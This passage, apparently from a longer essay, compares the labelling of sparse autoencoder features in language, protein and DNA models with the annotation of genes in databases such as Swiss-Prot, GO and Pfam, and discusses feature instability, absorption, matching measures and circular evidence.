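Before training, software fills a dictionary with random numbers that depend on a starting value called the seed. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the seed and kept the network, the text and its order the same.

Each feature has a direction that it adds to the rebuilt activity and another that determines when it is active. An algorithm paired the features of two dictionaries one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible, once for each kind of direction. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it got the same partner both times and the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both cases. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions are identical, and 0 that they are at right angles.)

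By this rule, two dictionaries of 32,768 features for the small model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries of about 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one of them had no counterpart in the other eight. The overlap was larger for small dictionaries and for an older type of autoencoder. Earlier studies of GPT-2 used small dictionaries of that older type and found that more than 90% of features were shared.

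Some unshared features had good labels. One was active on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 in a detection test. Its nearest partner in the other dictionary was active on fragments of words. A catalogue of that dictionary would have no entry for those country names, and a reader might wrongly conclude that Pythia does not represent them.

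Later work makes the instability look less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2 and counted how often each feature of one dictionary reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the others, but few features were close to that average. Many reappeared in almost every dictionary, and a smaller group in almost none.

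The unstable features mattered much less in GPT-2. Because they are active less often, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features, but this still degraded the reconstruction far less. The labels also differed, with "substring" appearing in 38.9% of those for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones. GPT-5 could tell the two kinds apart from the labels alone with 88% accuracy.

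Unstable features from different runs also covered much the same region of the activity space, although their individual directions differed. Similarly, two maps of the same field can have grids at different angles. Some of the instability therefore comes from how a dictionary divides up a real region.

The features a dictionary contains also depend on the amount of training text. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared dictionaries trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, the smaller runs reconstructed the model's activity almost as well as the reference. But for one common type of autoencoder, only 2% of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that two dictionaries contain the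 same features.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger dictionaries often divide a feature into narrower ones, which researchers call splitting. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) describes a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B with one feature for tokens that begin with a lowercase "l" and another for those that begin with a capital "L". This splitting does little harm, since a vocabulary like GO's could put both features under a broader term.

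Absorption does more harm because it leaves gaps in the broader feature, as when the "tennis" feature was inactive on rackets. Chanin and colleagues, who named absorption, show why it doesn't make the dictionary less accurate. If the direction of the "short" feature includes the "starts with S" direction, the "starts with S" feature can stay inactive on the word "short" and the reconstruction is just as good.

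Chanin and colleagues first reproduced absorption with artificial data made from four known features. The dictionary recovered the features exactly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only together with another.

They then found the same thing in Gemma 2 2B. Feature 6510 of a dictionary for layer 3 looks like a detector for words beginning with S, but it is inactive on "short", where feature 1085 is active instead. When the researchers prompted the model for the first letter of "short" and removed one feature at a time, removing feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer. The effect disappeared when they took the "starts with S" component out of feature 1085 and repeated the test. So feature 1085, the feature for "short", was also supplying the information about the word's first letter.

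The label "starts with S" for feature 6510 would pass most tests but fail on some words, and nobody could predict which ones from the label. Chanin and colleagues found this failure, called absorption, in all of the hundreds of dictionaries they tested, and it was more frequent in larger and sparser ones.

Two copies of a duplicated gene can also divide a function between them, but that division is a property of the organism. Feature absorption depends on the dictionary size and sparsity a researcher chooses, and those choices don't change the network.

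### Evidence that some features persist

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that the variation is compatible with a fixed set of underlying features. In their theory, a dictionary too small for the whole set learns the features most common in its training text, and a larger one keeps these and adds rarer ones.

They illustrate the reasoning with a person who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and can have only a few words in her vocabulary. She might invent "sidewalktree", but she would then need a clumsy combination of words to describe a tree standing alone. Separate words for "tree" and "sidewalk" would serve her better, even with so few words.

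Peng and colleagues tested the theory on dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features for two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the features in dictionaries of roughly 4,000 had a match in all five larger sizes. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, an older method of finding directions in data.

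The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting will return in a large enough dictionary. Peng and colleagues tested this on three hierarchies, including places and biological species, and recovered every level best at the two largest dictionary sizes. In some cases the broad feature disappeared and came back.

This conflicts with Chanin and colleagues' view that changing a dictionary's size or sparsity will not solve absorption. The studies used different kinds of model, and nobody has settled the question by running both tests on the same model. The persistence result is compatible with the low overlap between seeds if the common features are stable and most of the rarer ones in a large dictionary are not. Paulo and Belrose found that the features shared by all nine dictionaries included the most frequently active ones, though some unshared features were also active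 often.

### Resemblance without descent

Annotation transfer between proteins relies on common descent. Separately trained networks have no common ancestor, so a feature in one did not inherit its role from a similar feature in another. Fine-tuned models are an exception, since developers make them by training an existing model further. Dictionaries can also share something like an ancestor if they start from the same random numbers. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google DeepMind used one seed for all the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, its set for the Gemma 2 models. Features from different layers may therefore match partly because of the shared seed.

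Features do seem to recur across unrelated networks, although few studies have measured this. Lan and colleagues, whom Ghosh and colleagues cite, found that the spaces covered by features are similar across language models. The most direct result comes from *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), in which researchers first translated the activity of four models into a common form and then trained a single dictionary of 32,768 features on it. Each input activated 32 features. Any two models had an overlap of about 0.6, measured as

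overlap = features active in both ÷ features active in either

An overlap of 0.6 means that two sets of 32 features shared about 24, out of 40 distinct features in total. The overlap was as high for pairs that included OLMo, a fifth model that the dictionary was not trained on. One feature responded to numbers and another to words for nationalities in all the models shown. But the translation step makes the models' activity more alike before the dictionary processes it, so the result does not show that separate dictionaries would find the same features.

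Features that recur across networks resemble unrelated enzymes that share an EC number because they catalyse the same reaction. A catalogue could likewise give features in two networks the same term if tests on both supported it.

What counts as a match is itself uncertain. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures and prove that they can disagree. Two features can have identical directions and never be active on the same text. Two others can be active on exactly the same text with directions at right angles. In a simplified case, where the rest of the network transforms the activity in a fixed way,

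causal similarity = activation similarity × cosine of the two directions after the transformation

Features that are never active together cannot have similar effects across a body of text, even if their directions are similar. The choice of measure should therefore depend on what the label describes. The right-hand column of the table applies this to the rule for copying labels.

| Measure | What it compares | What it could support copying |
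|---|---|---|
| Direction | The numbers that each feature adds to the rebuilt activity | Nothing on its own |
| Activation | How active each feature is on the same text | A statement about what activates the feature |
| Causal | How the output changes when each feature is removed | A statement about the feature's effect |

A rule that allows each feature only one partner also fails when features split. Suppose a "starts with L" feature splits into one for lowercase, with 70% of its energy (its average squared activity), and one for capitals, with 30%. Suvorikova and colleagues' formula gives these activation similarities to the original of √0.7 ≈ 0.84 and √0.3 ≈ 0.55. With a cut-off of 0.7, a program would match the original feature to the first and miss the second. Suvorikova and colleagues instead calculate what fraction of each feature goes to each possible counterpart, so the split appears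 as 70% and 30%.

### Why the comparison is still useful

Genes and features differ most in what a record refers to. Labelling them poses much the same problem, because both fields have millions of items and have tested very few. A label on an unstable feature can still be right or wrong about that feature. Evidence codes, NOT qualifiers and dated releases suit such labels because they do not require the items to be natural units.

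Features are easier to test than genes. When biologists disable a gene, a related gene can hide the effect, as with Cadps. In a neural network, Chanin and colleagues removed one component of one feature on one word and left everything else as it was. Anyone with the same network and dictionary can repeat that test with little effort.

A precise intervention still needs a careful design. A dictionary rebuilds the activity h imperfectly, leaving an error e. If a researcher replaces h with an edited reconstruction, she also deletes e, and the output may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a critical survey of 138 studies, give the version that avoids this:

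h′ = h + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the features' strengths before and after the edit, and D contains their directions. The edit adds only the intended change and leaves the error as it was.

Even then, a successful edit can mislead researchers about how the model normally produces its answer. The survey describes a case from Makelov and colleagues in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route the model does not normally use. Part of the edited direction varied with the concept but had no influence on the output, and the other part influenced the output but was usually dormant.

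### Features labelled from Swiss-Prot

The two kinds of catalogue meet in models trained on proteins and DNA. Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, trained sparse autoencoders on a small version of ESM-2, a network that learns to fill in hidden amino acids in protein sequences. Each of its six layers has 320 neurons, and each dictionary has 10,240 features. Simon and Zou then compared the features with Swiss-Prot:

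1. They drew 50,000 proteins from Swiss-Prot and marked every amino acid as belonging or not belonging to each annotated concept, such as a type of domain or binding site. They evaluated 433 concepts.
2. They scaled each feature so that its maximum activity was 1, and tried five thresholds for counting it as active.
3. For each feature and concept, they calculated precision as the share of the feature's active amino acids that belonged to the concept. Recall was the share of the concept's domains in which the feature was active at least once.
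4. They combined the two into an F1 score at the best threshold. A pair counted as a match if it scored above 0.5 on one half of the proteins and again on the other half.

They counted recall by domain because many features are active at only a few positions in a long stretch. Feature 7653, for example, is active on two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its recall was 0.011 by amino acid and 1.0 by domain.

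| What Simon and Zou compared with Swiss-Prot | Most matches in any layer | Concepts matched |
|---|---|---|
| Features of ESM-2 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons of ESM-2 | 46 | 15 |
| Features of ESM-2 with its weights shuffled | 0 | 0 |

The shuffled network is a good control, because Heap and colleagues found that automatic scores hardly differed between trained and random language models. In the shuffled network, the matches disappeared, except for hundreds of features that each picked out one type of amino acid. ESM-2 learned from sequences without the labels, so it cannot have memorised them.

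The bar for a match is fairly low, though. A feature with perfect recall passes with a precision just above one third, so nearly two thirds of its activity could be outside the concept. Three features matched a barrel-shaped structure found in one family of bacterial receptors. Only one was specific to that family, with an F1 score of 0.998. The other two scored 0.793 and 0.611 and were also active on other kinds of barrels, so labelling them with the receptor family would be overprediction.

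Swiss-Prot concepts covered fewer than 20% of the features, so Simon and Zou had Claude 3.5 Sonnet describe a random sample of 1,200. The model wrote each description from about 40 proteins and their Swiss-Prot information, then used it to predict how active the feature would be on new proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual activity was 0.72.

### Starting from a concept instead of a feature

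A labelling model can often identify what passages of English have in common, but it can tell little from a list of DNA letters. So the team behind Evo 2, a DNA model from the non-profit Arc Institute, also started from concepts that a DNA model should need, such as coding sequences (the stretches that contain instructions for proteins), and looked for the matching features.

Their method is a subtraction. They run a long stretch of DNA through the model and average every feature's activity over the coding positions, then over the non-coding ones. For each feature they calculate

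difference = average activity in coding DNA − average activity elsewhere

and keep the few features with the largest differences. Suppose one feature averages 0.9 in coding DNA and 0.1 elsewhere, while another averages 2.0 in both because it responds to bacterial DNA in general. The second is more active, but its difference is zero, so it drops out.

*Interpreting Evo 2*, by Goodfire, which trained the dictionary, reports features for coding sequences, common shapes within proteins and DNA left behind by viruses. Goodfire checked many of them with the domain-based F1 score used in InterPLM. This check matters because the subtraction produces a list of top features even for a concept the model has not learned. Searching from concepts also misses features for concepts that nobody thought to look for.

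Interventions are harder to interpret in models of DNA and proteins than in models of text. A person can read an edited language model's output and see that "coffin" has become "casket", but nobody can judge a new stretch of DNA by reading it. Goodfire described its attempts to steer Evo 2 as early work. Simon and Zou chose a simple case in which they could measure success, proteins that repeat the amino acid glycine at every third position. When they increased the activation of certain features at one glycine, ESM-2 gave a higher probability to another glycine three positions later.

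### Using features to annotate proteins

If a feature marks a known structure, it can also point to proteins whose entries lack that annotation. Silberg, Simon and Zou (2025), in *Towards functional annotation with latent protein language model features*, built a process for deciding which features are reliable enough for this:

1. They compare each feature with more than 20 annotation sources, including codes that run from general to specific.
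2. They line up the three-dimensional structures of the proteins around the places where the feature is active, and check that the shapes agree.
3. A language model writes a description of the feature.

The process found at least 491 missing annotations in CATH, a database that classifies protein domains by shape. Silberg and colleagues also tried the features on metagenomic proteins, which biologists know only from DNA collected in places such as soil or seawater. Of the 10,240 features, 615 (6%) marked consistently similar structures in these proteins. The team used these 615 features to match at least 8,077 metagenomic proteins to characterised proteins.

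The structural check is the most valuable step because it does not depend on anyone's labels. But a similar shape does not guarantee a similar function, as the relatives of scorpion toxins show, so the 8,077 matches are better treated as suggestions for a curator than as annotations.

### Where the evidence is circular

These studies show that features can correspond to categories that biologists defined for other reasons. This supports the idea that features are more than noise, but the evidence is less independent than it looks.

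Simon and Zou trained 20 dictionaries for each layer and reported counts for the one that agreed best with Swiss-Prot. They tested the matches on separate proteins, which rules out most lucky matches but does not make the chosen dictionary typical. Claude wrote its feature descriptions partly from Swiss-Prot information, and it also had this information for the new proteins when it predicted the features' activity on them. Some of the correlation of 0.72 may therefore reflect how informative Swiss-Prot is.

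Curators infer many Swiss-Prot annotations from sequence patterns. If a feature detects the same pattern, it will match the annotation whether or not the protein has the annotated function. Such a match shows that ESM-2 learned what the annotators looked for, but it isn't experimental evidence of the protein's function.

Errors and gaps in the database also count against good features. A feature that correctly identified glutathione transferases could have scored lower on the soybean protein while Swiss-Prot had it mislabelled. Simon and Zou found that feature 939 marks a short pattern called the Nudix box and is strongly active on one protein, B2GFH1, whose Swiss-Prot entry does not mention it. Another database, InterPro, records the pattern there, so the omission was probably Swiss-Prot's. But InterPro also works from sequence patterns. Without an outside source, nobody could tell whether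 a mismatch came from a gap in the database or an error in the feature.

Two smaller studies give further reasons for caution. *SAEs on AIDO.Cell* (2026), a project blog post on a model of gene activity in single cells, reports that 64% of features had top genes enriched for some GO term, compared with about 34% of neurons. But independent component analysis, a much simpler way to split up the model's activity, found directions whose GO terms were almost equally specific. Agreement with GO does not show that a sparse autoencoder found the right units. In *Hidden State Genomics*, researchers labelled features of another DNA model by their correlation with reference maps of regulatory DNA. The labels were inconsistent across layers and could not support causal claims, so the researchers turned to interventions.

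### Are features the wrong thing to catalogue?

A sceptic could accept all the practices of gene databases and still object that features are not worth the effort of cataloguing. Lamsiyah and colleagues collect much of the evidence for this view.

Researchers tested ways to make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. Directions calculated straight from the model's activity scored 84.5, and directions from a sparse autoencoder scored 42.3. The methods used different layers, so the autoencoder may not be the only cause of the gap. In classification, the apparent advantage of autoencoder features shrank in comparisons with stronger classifiers trained on the original activity. On artificial data made from 128 known features, one type of autoencoder recovered 98.4% of them when it could use 20 features per input, but only 23.4% when it could use 50. Researchers studying a real network do not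 know in advance how many features per input the autoencoder should use.

The survey separates four claims: that a dictionary recovers the true structure, that a label predicts when a feature is active, that the feature takes part in the network's own computation, and that it is useful for a task. Evidence for one does not establish the others. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend starting with an ordinary classifier when the target is known, and with a directly computed direction for steering. They do not conclude that researchers should abandon sparse autoencoder features, and they see the strongest case for sparse autoencoders where many questions can draw on one reusable vocabulary of features, which is the purpose of a catalogue.

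The alternatives also have problems. Neurons come closest to genes in one respect, because neuron 500 of a layer is the same neuron for everyone who uses that model. But most neurons have no good short label, as OpenAI found in 2023. Groups of features may be more stable than single features, since Gerasimov and colleagues found regions that recurred across runs, but a region that covers many word fragments is hard to name.

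Biologists also catalogue things that are defined partly by human choices. Pfam's curators, for example, decide how broad each pattern should be, so a Pfam pattern is probably a better counterpart for a feature than a gene is. Pfam patterns are useful because each refers to proteins that exist independently of it, so a biologist can check a doubtful pattern against them.

For features, the network has that role. If researchers replace sparse autoencoders with a better method, the label on feature 15291 will lose its value along with the dictionary it belongs to. But they could still run the passages written to test a label through the same network, and they could raise or lower the activation along a stored direction without the rest of the dictionary.
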